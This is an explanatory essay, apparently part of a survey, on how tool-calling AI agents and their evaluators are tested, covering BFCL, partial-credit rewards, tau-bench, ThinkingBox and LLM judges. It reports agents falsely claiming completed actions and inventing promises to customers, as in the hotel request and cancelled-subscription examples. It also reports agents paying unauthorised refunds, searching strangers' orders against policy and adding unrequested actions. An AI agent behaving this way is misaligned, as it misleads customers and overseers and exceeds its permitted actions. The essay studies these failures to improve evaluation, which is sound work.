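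Argument names can be slightly wrong or entirely invented. *RGFC* (2026) scores the two mistakes separately. For example, `orderid` is a slight variation on the real argument `order_id`, while `discount` matches nothing in the schema. *RGFC* also checks values against the user's request, so a number must match one the user wrote. It exempts values that the request gives no way to check, such as a ticker symbol inferred from a company name. Checking against the request works well when the request contains everything the call needs. But in the refund example, order 5531 and $40 came from the search result, not the customer, so an evaluator with only the customer's message could not tell them from invented values.

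When a request needs several calls, models often make too few. On 200 such BFCL requests, one of three fine-tuned models made the wrong number of calls 36% of the time, and made the right number but got a name or value wrong only 7% of the time. The other two models made the wrong number of calls 10% and 5.5% of the time.

The state of the environment is the hardest condition to check from the text of a call. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a test set for evaluators that score single steps, includes an example in which a user asks an agent to find files with "test" in their names and then copy the images and text files into a directory called `backup_tests`. The agent finds the files, then calls `cp`, the copying tool, with file paths. It has understood the request and picked a sensible tool, but this version of `cp` works only on files and directories inside the current directory,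 so the agent must first change directory with `cd`. After that, a `cp` call with plain file names would be right, though the same call would have failed one step earlier. To catch the mistake, an evaluator needs to know both the tool's restriction and which directory the agent is in.

### How BFCL checks a call

One reason there was no standard test of function calling before BFCL, according to Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, is that it is hard to decide when a call is valid. Running every call would require working copies of thousands of tools. For most single-turn tests, BFCL instead compares the structure of the call with a stored reference. If the refund were one of its tests, the reference would look roughly like this:

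```
{"refund_item": {"order_id": ["5531"],
                 "item_id":  ["1"],
                 "amount":   [40]}}
```

Each list holds the allowed values for one argument. Here each has a single entry, but the list for an American state could hold both "Illinois" and "IL". The *BFCL Practical Guide* (2026), an AI-generated page that broadly agrees with published descriptions, gives the order of the checks:

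1. The checker parses the model's output into an *abstract syntax tree*, a structure with the function name at the top and the arguments and their values beneath it. Details of layout, such as spaces between arguments, disappear.
2. The function name must match. The checker accepts an underscore in place of a full stop, because some vendors' interfaces rename tools that way.
3. All required arguments must be present, and the call must not contain arguments that are missing from the schema.
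4. Each value must have the right type, with some tolerance. The whole number 40 passes where the schema requires a decimal, but the string "40" doesn't.
5. Each value must equal one of the allowed values.

A call to `refund_order` fails at step 2, and a refund for the desk fails at step 5. BFCL accepts several independent calls in any order, but one mismatch fails the entire answer.

The procedure works much less well outside BFCL's own tests. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) revised the checker in *Switchcraft*, a Microsoft Research project that picks the cheapest suitable model for each call, and ran both versions on the same outputs from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat. On BFCL's single-turn tests, the original checker marked 84.1% of answers correct and the revised one 86.7%. On xLAM, a Salesforce data set of 60,000 requests, the original marked 17.4% correct and the revised one 82.3%. A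 developer who used the original checker outside BFCL could wrongly conclude that a good model gets most calls wrong.

Some of the rejected answers were identical to the reference. BFCL's checker has no entry for the standard schema type "object", so it stops with an error on any schema that uses it and marks the answer wrong. It also has no entry for "number", the type of `amount` in the refund schema, so the shop would have to relabel that argument before using the checker.

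The revised checker accepts a multi-word string if a small language model rates it as similar enough to the reference, so it could let through a sentence with one important word changed. The researchers checked their version with unit tests, manual review and an LLM judge. They say the original BFCL checker ignores only differences in capitalisation between strings, but according to the guide it also ignores spaces and common punctuation. The failures they print don't show which description is right, since "15 June" and "15th June" differ under either rule.

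### Multi-turn tests, the current version and scores

BFCL's multi-turn tests check the outcome of a model's calls instead of comparing each call with a reference. The model works in a simulated environment, such as a file system or a travel booking service, and can make several calls and read their results before its turn ends. The checker then compares the state of the environment with the state that the reference calls produce, and checks that the model obtained the results that those calls return. A model can therefore make a mistake, repair it and still pass. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues found at least one failed call in 12% to 45% of correct turns, depending on the model. According to *Notation Matters* (2026), some multi-turn tests leave out a function or an argument that the model needs, and others have very long contexts.

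The current version, BFCL V4, adds tests of web search, memory management and sensitivity to formatting, according to the project's package page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. According to the *BFCL Practical Guide*, search and memory make up 40% of the total score, multi-turn tests 30%, single-turn calls 20%, and tests of when not to call a tool 10%. The matching procedure described above therefore determines only a small part of a model's total score.

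On samples of BFCL's tests, scored mostly with the revised checker, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues obtained these results for two OpenAI models:

| Tests | GPT-5.3-chat | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, written for BFCL (100) | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Single-turn, contributed by users (139) | 79.1% | 77.7% |
| Multi-turn, scored by turn (150) | 62.0% | 77.3% |

The multi-turn figures may be too low because the test software required a tool call in every reply. Both models kept calling tools up to the limit of 21, and an extra call could undo a turn they had already solved. On the other hand, each turn started from a correct history, whereas BFCL's own score requires every turn in a conversation to pass.

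OpenAI has since released stronger models, and the leading models of late 2026 probably have little left to gain on the simplest single-turn tests. How well they do on the other tests is less certain, because a more capable model doesn't always score higher on BFCL. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) reports that in August 2025 GPT-5 scored 72.9% on the single-turn tests written for BFCL, while the older GPT-4o scored 83.9% and a specially trained model with 4 billion parameters scored 88.5%. OpenAI's o3 scored zero on every category of parallel calls, which looks more like a mismatch between the test and the way the model usually makes calls than an inability to call two tools.

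### All-or-nothing matching and partial credit

Under all-or-nothing matching, a refund call with one wrong digit scores the same as gibberish. That is reasonable for a payment but causes a problem in reinforcement learning. If a model fails a task eight times out of eight, every attempt scores zero, and the training procedure has no basis for favoring one over another. Partial credit provides that basis by scoring closer attempts higher. Evaluators sometimes use it outside training too. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test set of conversations, grades text values by how closely they match the reference and everything else as right or wrong.

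Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, trained models with a partial-credit rule of this form:

reward = max(0, 0.2 · format + 0.3 · name + 0.5 · arguments − 0.1 · surplus)

- *Format* is 1 if the output parses into a list of calls. If it doesn't, the whole reward is 0.
- *Name* is the share of reference calls that the rule can pair with a predicted call to the same function.
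- *Arguments* is the share of reference arguments with matching values, averaged over those pairs. Each argument that the reference lacks reduces a pair's share by a quarter.
- *Surplus* is the number of predicted calls beyond the number in the reference.

Before comparing values, the rule converts numeric strings to numbers and ignores capitalisation, so "40" matches 40. When the correct action is not to call a tool, a separate rule gives the model 1 for making no call and 0 for making any.

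Suppose the agent picks `refund_item`, order 5531 and $40, but gives item 2, the desk. Two of its three arguments match, so it earns

0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 · (2/3) ≈ 0.83

The same rule gives the following rewards to other outputs. The row with a currency assumes that `refund_item` has an optional `currency` argument that defaults to US dollars.

| Agent's output | The shop pays | Reward |
|---|---|---|
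| Refund the lamp, $40 | $40, correctly | 1.00 |
| Refund the lamp, then the desk, in two calls | $200 | 0.90 |
| Refund the lamp and state the currency as US dollars | $40, correctly | 0.875 |
| Refund the desk, $40 | $40, for the wrong item | 0.83 |
| Refund the desk, $160 | $160, for the wrong item | 0.67 |
| `refund_order` | $200 | 0.20 |
| Ask the customer a question | Nothing | 0.20 at most |

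The two ways of refunding the entire order cost the shop the same amount, but one scores 0.90 and the other 0.20. A harmless argument lowers the agent's score more than an unwanted refund of $160 does. The scores measure how much of the reference the agent reproduced, which is only loosely related to how much harm it did.

This matters less in training than the table suggests, as long as the agent sometimes finds the right call. Laskar and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of attempts at each task (eight in this study) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A correct refund still scores highest. But if all eight attempts are wrong, the agent learns to favour refunding the desk over asking the customer a question.

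*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of partial credit. If a rule adds up points for names and arguments separately, a call to the wrong tool can earn points for arguments that happen to match, so `refund_order` would get credit for the correct order number. The paper's rule gives 0.4 for the right tool name, 0.3 more if the argument names are also right, and the last 0.3 only if every value is right too. A refund for the desk then earns 0.7 and `refund_order` earns nothing, apart from a small term for format.

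With a model of 7 billion parameters, this rule led to 72.2% accuracy on API-Bank, another test of tool use, compared with 65.3% for an additive rule and 64.8% for all-or-nothing scoring. The way a rule grants partial credit seems to matter more than whether it grants any. But Liu and colleagues' rule doesn't penalize extra calls, so the agent that refunds the lamp and then the desk gets full marks. Laskar and colleagues' rule already ignores the arguments of a call to the wrong tool and does subtract something for the second refund, but neither rule is fit to decide whether a payment should go ahead.

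### Imitation against reinforcement learning

Laskar and colleagues used their rule to compare GRPO with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate the reference calls. They trained six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three public data sets and a mixture of them. They also tried fine-tuning on half the data, then GRPO on the other half. They report the share of test requests for which a model reproduced every reference call.

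When the training and test requests came from the same data set, fine-tuning beat the untrained model in all 18 combinations of model and data set and was the best method in 15. The smallest model's score on xLAM rose from 66.0% to 85.6%. When the test requests came from a different data set, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 comparisons and fine-tuning in 19, but GRPO's average lead was less than one percentage point. Using the two methods in sequence rarely helped.

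The choice of training data mattered about as much as the training method. Training the 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on a data set called ToolACE cut its accuracy on xLAM from 76.6% to 41.4%, while fine-tuning on the same data left it at 75.5%. The mixture of data sets was the safest choice overall.

Part of fine-tuning's advantage may come from exact matching, which rewards a model for following the conventions it learned by imitating a data set, such as whether to write out default values. That would help explain why the advantage disappears on other data sets. The study also doesn't show whether partial credit helped GRPO, because all the main results use it. It covers only one family of models, and GRPO used far more computing power per example.

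### Hard cases

Default values make calls harder to judge because a call can include them or leave them out with the same effect. In one case from Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, a model called a game statistics tool to get 50 players. The reference call also contained `page=0`, which the schema listed as the default. BFCL's checker rejected the model's call, although both calls do the same thing. The revised checker accepts an omission when the documented default equals the reference value.

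That verdict is right if the reference is what the user wanted. But suppose `refund_item` paid in store credit by default. An agent that omitted the payment method would then give store credit to a customer who asked for money back. The agent is responsible for the default even though the customer never mentioned it.

Whether an extra argument is harmless depends on what the software does with it. If the refund tool had an optional `reason` argument that it only stored in a log, adding "damaged" would be harmless, and an evaluator that marked the call wrong would be too strict. If the schema had no such argument, the software might ignore it or refuse the whole request. An evaluator that only compares the call with the reference treats both cases the same way.

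Different orders can be equally good when the calls don't affect each other. An agent working out sales tax for purchases in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland can start with any city. If two items had arrived damaged, the agent could refund either one first. But it could not refund an item before searching for the order, because the refund needs the search result. Nor could an agent copy the files before changing directory, because the copy depends on the directory that `cd` sets. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues therefore compare calls in sequence for a data set in which earlier calls change the environment for later ones.

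Order can also matter within a single argument, as it would in a list of stops on a delivery route. It makes no difference to a set of keywords, but BFCL's checker rejected a book search with the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery" because the reference listed them in the opposite order.

An ambiguous request may have no single correct tool call. In the CONFETTI test set, a user asks to fly on 25 December, and the reference call specifies 2023, though nothing in the conversation indicates the year. An agent that chose another year, or sensibly asked which one the user meant, would fail. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues added missing dates to 85 of the 506 entries. They also corrected 71 wrong references, including one that gave a checking account number when the user had asked about savings. Altogether they changed 27% of the entries, so flaws in the original test set caused some of the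 failures it recorded.

Adding the year makes the test fairer, but it also removes the cases in which a good agent would ask for clarification. A shop can't edit its customers' messages, so when a customer with two lamps complains about "the lamp", the shop's evaluator has to accept a question as the correct step and reject a refund for either lamp, even if the agent guesses the right one.

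## Judging the end state and judging the path to it

The customer with the damaged lamp cares about the end state, and the shop also cares how the agent got there. An evaluator can judge the end state or the *path*, meaning the steps that led to it, and the two verdicts can contradict each other.

Suppose the customer writes without giving a customer number. The agent calls `find_orders` for six people with the same surname, reads what five strangers have bought, finds the lamp and refunds $40. The shop forbids such searches, but they don't change the database, which ends up as it should. An evaluator that looked only at the end state would pass the run.

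Now say the customer bought the same lamp in March and again in June, and the June lamp arrived broken. The agent searches with the right customer number, takes the first lamp in the results and calls `refund_item` with a real order number, a real item and the right amount. The payment system confirms the refund, but it is recorded on the March order, and the shop's records still show the broken lamp as paid for. An evaluator that checked the calls for valid names, types and values would pass this run too, unless it had a reference with the June order number.

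### The τ-bench family

The best-known end-state tests belong to the τ-bench family. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, launched the first version in June 2024. In each task, an agent with tools must follow a written policy while serving a customer. A second language model plays the customer from private instructions and may, for example, give its customer number only when the agent asks. According to *τ-Bench*, the paper that introduced the test and pass^k, a program compares the database at the end of the conversation with a goal state that people annotated in advance.

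For the refund, the goal state would be the starting database plus one refund of $40 for item 1. Comparing the final database with this goal state corrects several errors that partial credit produced. A call that needlessly states the currency passes because it leaves the same database. An agent that refunds the lamp and then the desk fails, as does one that calls `refund_order`. The simulated customer also lets the agent ask which of two lamps broke without losing points.

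The method needs a single correct end state for each task. According to the blog post *Tau-Bench*, the researchers rewrote any task with several valid outcomes until it had only one. That rules out cases where staff have discretion, such as a shop that would allow either a refund or a replacement lamp.

The original release had 165 tasks, 115 in a shop and 50 at an airline, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. In 2025, Sierra's τ²-bench added telephone support, where the customer acts too. The agent might ask the customer to restart the phone. Some of the faults in these tasks have no fix. In those cases, according to *Tau3 Bench*, an online guide to the tasks, the program checks the environment and also requires one particular action, a transfer to a human. This is probably because an agent that did nothing could otherwise pass.

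The current version, τ³-bench, dates from March 2026. It adds spoken conversations and a banking domain, and corrects older tasks after outside audits, according to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*. In banking, the agent doesn't receive the policy at the start. It has to find the rules, and some of its tools, in 698 documents. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the paper on this domain, still bases the reward on the final database. A program grades all but one of the 97 tasks without an LLM judge, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026).

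Models now score near the maximum in the older domains. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on telephone support. Banking is harder. The best score at launch was 25.5%, by GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 later raised it to 37.4%, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a percentage point behind. The agents' search tools may have differed between these tests, so part of the rise may not come from the models. GPT-5.5 was also less consistent than its average score suggests, since its pass^4, the rate at which it solved a task in all four attempts, was only 20.6%.

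Sierra also found that many models carry out the expected actions and then add something nobody requested, such as a fraud dispute alongside an order for a replacement card. Comparing databases catches this, because the dispute is a record that the goal state lacks. It also catches a skipped or misplaced step if the step affects what the tools write, but it misses the search through five strangers' orders, which changes no records.

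### Leaving the path open

Most tasks have more than one good path. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a test that requires four calls in a fixed order. The test would reject an agent that opened the support ticket first, skipped an unnecessary profile lookup or retried a search after a temporary error. However, *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators who focus on final answers overlook whether the agent chose the right tools, filled in the right arguments and called the tools in the right order.

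*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), an Apple project, uses *milestones* to get some of the benefits of both approaches. A milestone is an event that a successful run should reach, either midway or at the end, and the evaluator looks for it in whatever trajectory the agent produces. For the refund, a developer could require that the search return order 5531 and that the database later hold a $40 refund for the lamp. An agent that searched twice or asked a question in between would still pass, while one that guessed the order number would miss the first milestone. These two milestones wouldn't catch the forbidden searches, so the developer would have to anticipate those and add a check.

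MCP-Atlas instead scores the agent's answer against a list of facts, which suits tasks where the outcome is an answer. It has 1,000 tasks that use 220 tools on 36 real MCP servers, and most tasks need three to six calls. For each task, Bandi and colleagues list the facts that a correct answer must contain. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gives each fact 1 if the answer states it correctly, 0.5 if it does so partly and 0 otherwise. The answer passes if the average exceeds 0.75. The researchers also store a reference trajectory, but use it only to diagnose failures.

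This method accepts any path and limits the judge to narrow factual questions. On a sample of 100 tasks, the judge agreed with the majority of three people 78% of the time, which is a fair amount of disagreement for questions meant to have clear answers. Rankings stayed stable when the researchers moved the threshold to 0.65 or 0.85. The best model in the first version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 62.3% of tasks, though later audits found errors in the test set.

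An answer with four of five facts right scores 0.8 and passes the threshold. That may be fine for a research summary, but not if the fifth fact is the amount of a refund. The judge also reads only the answer, so it would miss the error if an agent paid $200 and reported a $40 refund.

### ThinkingBox: 507 workflows, 20 runs each

Microsoft built ThinkingBox to catch false reports of this kind. In its opening example, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The agent checks the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty.

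The test set covers 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal support and a consulting firm's internal support. An end state is evidence about a run only if nothing else could have changed the records, so each attempt gets its own session:

1. The software starts new copies of the tool servers and loads the task's initial records.
2. The agent talks to a simulated user and calls tools through a proxy, a program that passes its calls to the right server.
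3. When the conversation ends, the software collects the resulting records with a tool that the agent never sees.
4. A program reduces the final database to a *hash*, a short code that changes if any record changes, and compares it with the hash of the expected database.
5. The software shuts the session down, even after a crash, so the next attempt starts clean.

For 30 tasks, an LLM judge also answers a narrow question about the agent's reply. In the hotel example, it checks whether the agent told the guest that a quiet room depends on availability. Microsoft uses a judge for this check because an agent can phrase the warning in many acceptable ways.

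Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on every task. They also checked how many failures a simpler evaluator would have missed, using 121,680 runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 failed. The simpler checks add up, so that each row includes the conditions above it:

| What the simpler evaluator requires | Failed runs that it would pass |
|---|---|
| The run ends normally with a final message | 84.9% |
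| The agent called at least one tool that changes records | 80.9% |
| The last tool response reported no error | 67.2% |

Even the strictest of these checks would have passed 53,697 failed runs. Only 41,827 runs succeeded, so at least 56% of the runs it would have passed left the wrong records. The database comparison found wrong values in 78% of failed runs and unintended extra changes in 43%.

These figures are strong evidence against trusting runs that merely look complete, but weaker evidence against judging calls, because none of the three checks covers the calls' arguments. An evaluator that compared each call with a reference or with the policy would have caught many of the wrong values. The 12 models also succeeded only about a third of the time on average. Stronger models would fail less often, so there would be fewer failures for the checks to miss.

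The repeated runs show large differences in consistency between models with similar averages. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks never passed | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 408 |
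| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 54 | 415 |

Task counts are more reliable here than the paper's pass^20 scores, which appear to mix two ways of estimating the same quantity. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Opus 5 had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed on every attempt and more than twice as many that it failed on every attempt. The pattern is even stronger for GPT-6 Astra, which had 147 tasks it never passed, compared with 31 for Kimi-K3.

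It is odd for a strong model to fail a task 20 times when weaker ones sometimes pass it. The model may consistently misread a policy, or it may consistently choose a defensible resolution that differs from the one expected state. Li and colleagues reviewed each task by hand and excluded those with conflicting resolutions, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Reading the trajectories would help to settle which explanation is right, so the path is useful even to a developer who grades only end states.

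Li and colleagues also used the verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, which raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 51.7% to 60.8%. On 477 of the 507 tasks, though, the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's reply to the customer. An agent that changes the right records on those tasks and then tells the customer something false still gets the full reward, so this training does little to encourage truthful reports.

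### What a judge misses when it reads only the reply

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested evaluators on runs whose faults were known exactly. Researchers usually get fault labels from people, who make mistakes. Mohammadi instead built a simulated support desk with seven tools and a fixed procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, pay the authorised refund or escalate, then reply. A script produces correct runs by following this procedure. A second program changes one step of a correct run and replays the calls, so the tool responses are genuine and the label is correct by construction.

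The set has 400 trajectories. Of these, 100 are correct and 300 contain one of six faults, with 50 trajectories per fault. Mohammadi compared several evaluators, including a checker with eight fixed rules and two LLM judges, both based on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One judge received only the customer's request and the agent's reply, while the other received every step and instructions to check each one.

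The last three columns below show how much more often each evaluator flagged the faulty runs than the correct runs they came from, in percentage points. A score of 100 means the evaluator flagged every faulty run and no correct ones, and 0 means it flagged both equally often.

| Fault | Right refund or escalation anyway? | Fixed rules | Judge reading the reply | Judge checking each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
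| Fetches the order again instead of the policy | Yes | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Fetches the policy for an invented product code | Yes | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Pays without checking eligibility | Only if a full refund is due | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Pays an unauthorised amount | No | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Stops early with a holding message | No | 100 | 66 | 96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0 | 16 | 18 |

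The comparison with correct runs matters because detection rates alone overstate the reply-reading judge's ability to find faults. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of the first four faults, but those faults leave the reply unchanged, so the judge received exactly the same text for the faulty run as for the correct one. It flagged certain replies whether or not the run was faulty, including those from 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds.

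Across all six faults, the reply-reading judge detected 61% of faulty runs and raised false alarms on 33 of the 100 correct ones. The step-checking judge detected 86% with no false alarms. If 5% of a shop's runs were faulty, only about 9% of the reply-reading judge's flags would point to a real fault. Zero false alarms in 100 correct runs doesn't rule out a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6% for the step-checking judge. At 3.6%, only about 55% of that judge's flags would be right.

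Neither judge looked at the end state. A τ-bench-style database comparison would fail the 125 runs that ended in the wrong refund or a missing escalation and pass the other 175. The step-checking judge flagged 98% of the runs with a wrong outcome and 77% of the rest.

The difference between the two judges comes partly from their instructions. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked only about the reply, it scored 69 points on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, compared with 100 when it was told to check each step. Even when asked only about the reply, it caught every payment that was unauthorised or skipped the eligibility check.

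Running the step-checking judge three times and taking the majority vote tripled the cost without a measurable gain. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, detected 99% of the faults but also flagged all 100 correct runs, so its verdicts don't help tell faulty runs from correct ones.

The invented promises are the most worrying result. In one run, the reply to the customer included a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, which appears nowhere in the trajectory. The step-checking judge found all six steps correct and passed the run. It always caught one invented promise, an apology with a voucher, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. An agent's message to the customer needs to be verified separately, and a judge may not compare it with the trajectory even when it has both.

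Mohammadi also looked at how often these faults happen, using the same Qwen model as the agent in 60 cases. The fixed rules and outcome check flagged 13 runs. In all 13, the agent had stopped early, which changes the reply. A judge that read the reply flagged 11 of these runs, but also 18 of the other 47. A judge that checked the steps flagged only 6 of the 13, and 4 of the other 47. The step-checking judge was therefore more selective on these runs but not clearly better. The sample is small, and the labels cover only some of the faults.

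Both models are small and old by late-2026 standards, so a current model would probably do better on the invented promises, but no model can improve on the reply-reading judge's four zeros because that judge's input contains nothing to detect.

### Inferring the end state when there is no backend

End-state grading needs an environment with real tools and records, which takes a lot of work to build. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) reports that AppWorld, a test set of simulated apps, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. Chuang and colleagues, a team at PayPal, tried to keep end-state grading but replace the environment with language models. They call this *proxy state-based evaluation*.

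For each task, a developer writes a *scenario* with the user's goal, the facts the user knows, the initial records, the expected final records and the expected behaviour of the agent. One language model simulates the user and others simulate the tools. After each tool call, a *state tracker*, also a language model, reads the whole history and infers what the database would now contain. It records a change only if the tool's response reported success. At the end, an LLM judge compares the inferred records and the conversation with the scenario.

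In the refund example, no payment system would exist. If the agent called `refund_order`, a model would generate a plausible confirmation, the tracker would record a $200 refund, and the judge would see that the scenario specified $40.

Chuang and colleagues report that their judges agree with people more than 90% of the time, but agreement was lower on the most important question, whether the agent had achieved the goal. When two experts labelled 50 conversations, agreement between both experts and the judge was 82.7% on that question and 94.7% on each of two questions about invented information. The three percentages average 90.7%, which may be the basis for the claim of more than 90%. None of the three corresponds to a whole number of conversations out of 50. They would fit an average over pairs of raters, in which case both experts and the judge all agreed less often than these percentages.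 In a separate check, three people judged 92% of 50 inferred states correct.

The weak point is that the same kind of model produces the evidence and judges it. The simulated tools read from the tracker's records, so a mistake by the tracker can spread to the next tool response and then to the agent. With the weaker GPT-4o as the tracker, the rate of invented tool information rose from 1.3% to 3.6%. Removing facts from the scenarios also raised the rate. Scores also depend on the judge. With GPT-5 as the agent, the measured task completion rate was 85.8% in the standard set-up and 75.8% when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results.

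All five agents in that comparison kept the same rank, even when Gemini took over every simulated role. The method therefore looks suitable for comparing models early in development, but a pass rate from it means little by itself. It also can't reveal effects that the scenario and the models leave out. If the shop's real `refund_order` also cancelled the customer's next delivery, a real test environment could show it, but the tracker would have no basis for recording it. And PayPal's agent makes its tool calls in ordinary language, so the test doesn't show whether an agent can fill in a strict schema.

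### Which tasks need both

The best reason to grade the end state is that it accepts good solutions the developer didn't foresee. In Mohammadi's study, one rule graded the path instead, requiring the agent to call the procedure's tools in a set sequence. It caught all 50 runs that fetched the order instead of the policy and raised no false alarms on the scripted runs. But on a real agent's runs, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the ordinary rules had passed. Some of those 27 may have skipped a step that mattered, but a developer who trusted the rule would have to investigate more than half of the runs that had appeared good.

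The best reason to grade the path is that agents can get the right result by luck or by breaking rules. Mohammadi cites research that found violations of procedure in some successful τ-bench runs. Princeton HAL's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)* scores rule-following separately from success, and a higher success rate doesn't always come with higher compliance. Two agents with success rates of 51.6% and 52.8% have compliance scores of 0.89 and 0.81, respectively.

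Lucky successes and rule-breaking have to be caught in different ways. An agent that never checks eligibility will still be right whenever the customer happens to be eligible. More varied tests can expose this habit without grading the path, because the agent will refund an ineligible customer and leave a wrong record. But extra tests won't expose the searches through strangers' orders if the evaluator sees only the orders and refunds. To catch those, the developer has to check the calls, or log every search and treat the log as part of the end state.

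The end state is usually enough when the agent works in a closed environment, the records capture every effect that matters and no rule limits how the agent may work. Sorting files in a test folder is such a task, and so is much of programming when the tests are good. Several kinds of task need both verdicts:

- Tasks with rules about what the agent may read, whose identity it must verify or who must approve an action. The final records may look the same whether or not it followed them.
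- Tasks in which temporary states do harm. An agent that refunds $200 and then takes back $160 leaves the right balance and a confused customer.
- Tasks in which the right outcome is to change nothing, such as refusing an ineligible refund. An agent that crashed at the start would leave the same records.
- Tasks used for training, where rewarding a lucky run encourages the shortcut that produced it.

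For these tasks, the evaluator can check the end state and a few rules about the path without prescribing every step. The shop could check that the database shows the expected refund, and that the agent searched only this customer's orders and confirmed eligibility before it paid. The agent could still search twice, ask a question or recover from an error. These checks don't cover the agent's closing message to the customer, so the shop would also need to compare that message with the database.

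## How evaluators are themselves tested

Anyone who relies on an evaluator needs to know how often it is wrong. An evaluator has *validity* if its verdicts match those experts would give on the same runs, and *repeatability* if it gives the same run the same verdict every time. It can have either property without the other.

A programmatic checker can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong if its reference is wrong. If the shop's reference lists item 2, the desk, the checker will reject the correct refund for the lamp every time. LLM judges can fail in a similar way. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, asked 21 models which of two written answers was better, and showed each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 0.95 out of 1 for repeatability, but their verdicts depended heavily on the order. Qwen 3 8B picked the answer in one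 position 69% of the time, while a judge with no position preference would pick it about half the time.

The opposite case is a judge that has an 80% chance of giving the right verdict each time it reads a run. Two of its verdicts on the same run will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), yet the majority of 11 verdicts will be right about 99% of the time. Voting removes only random errors, so it won't help if the judge misunderstands the refund policy and is wrong all 11 times.

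*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this kind of noise by having two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict. A majority vote needed 11 verdicts to match the 50-trial result with 95% probability. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between trials, so the rate is probably higher than it would be for a clear mistake like refunding a desk.

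Even a judge with its randomness turned off can change its verdicts after a software update. Mohammadi ran the two refund-desk judges in August and again in October, with the same model and prompts but a newer version of the software that runs the model. The judge that checked each step repeated 392 of its 400 verdicts, while the judge that read only the reply repeated 289.

### Agreement by chance

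The simplest measure of validity is the share of verdicts on which the evaluator and an expert agree. When nearly all steps are correct, though, a high share may mean little. Suppose a judge and an expert each call 90 of 100 steps correct, and they agree on 88. If they had assigned their labels at random, both would say "correct" on 81% of steps (0.9 × 0.9) and "wrong" on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so chance alone would give 82% agreement. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far they got beyond that:

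κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In this example, the judge and the expert agree that 84 steps are correct and 4 are wrong, so the expert confirms only 4 of the 10 steps the judge flagged. The automatic scorer in *ToolRobustBench* (2026) agreed with people on 89.5% of task outcomes, barely more than the 88% in this example, but its kappa was 0.78 because successes and failures were more evenly mixed, so chance agreement was only about 53%.

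*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test for agents that work with images, used one LLM judge for the agent and another for the simulated user. The agent judge agreed with the majority of three experts on 86 of 100 runs, a kappa of 0.71. That is close to the experts' kappa of 0.78 with one another, which is about the most that can be expected of a judge. The user judge agreed with an expert on 77 runs, but its kappa was only 0.14. The expert had found only 10 badly behaved users, so a judge that approved every user would have agreed on 90 runs. The user judge caught 4 of those 10 and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 90.

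In *AgentLTL* (2026), an LLM judge and a fixed rule each assessed whether an agent's answers were grounded in evidence from its tools. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs, with a kappa of 0.09. The judge accepted 6.4% of answers and the rule 20.9%, and the paper interprets the judge as a stricter version of the rule. The figures don't fit that interpretation, because the rule rejected most of the answers that the judge accepted. With 77.6% agreement, both can have accepted only about 2.5% of answers.

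Published kappas also need careful interpretation. Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge on MT-Bench, a test of chat answers. The judge with the highest kappa had raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51. If people had preferred each answer half the time, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. The remaining difference, between 0.70 and 0.51, probably arises because the researchers left ties out of raw agreement and apparently kept them in kappa.

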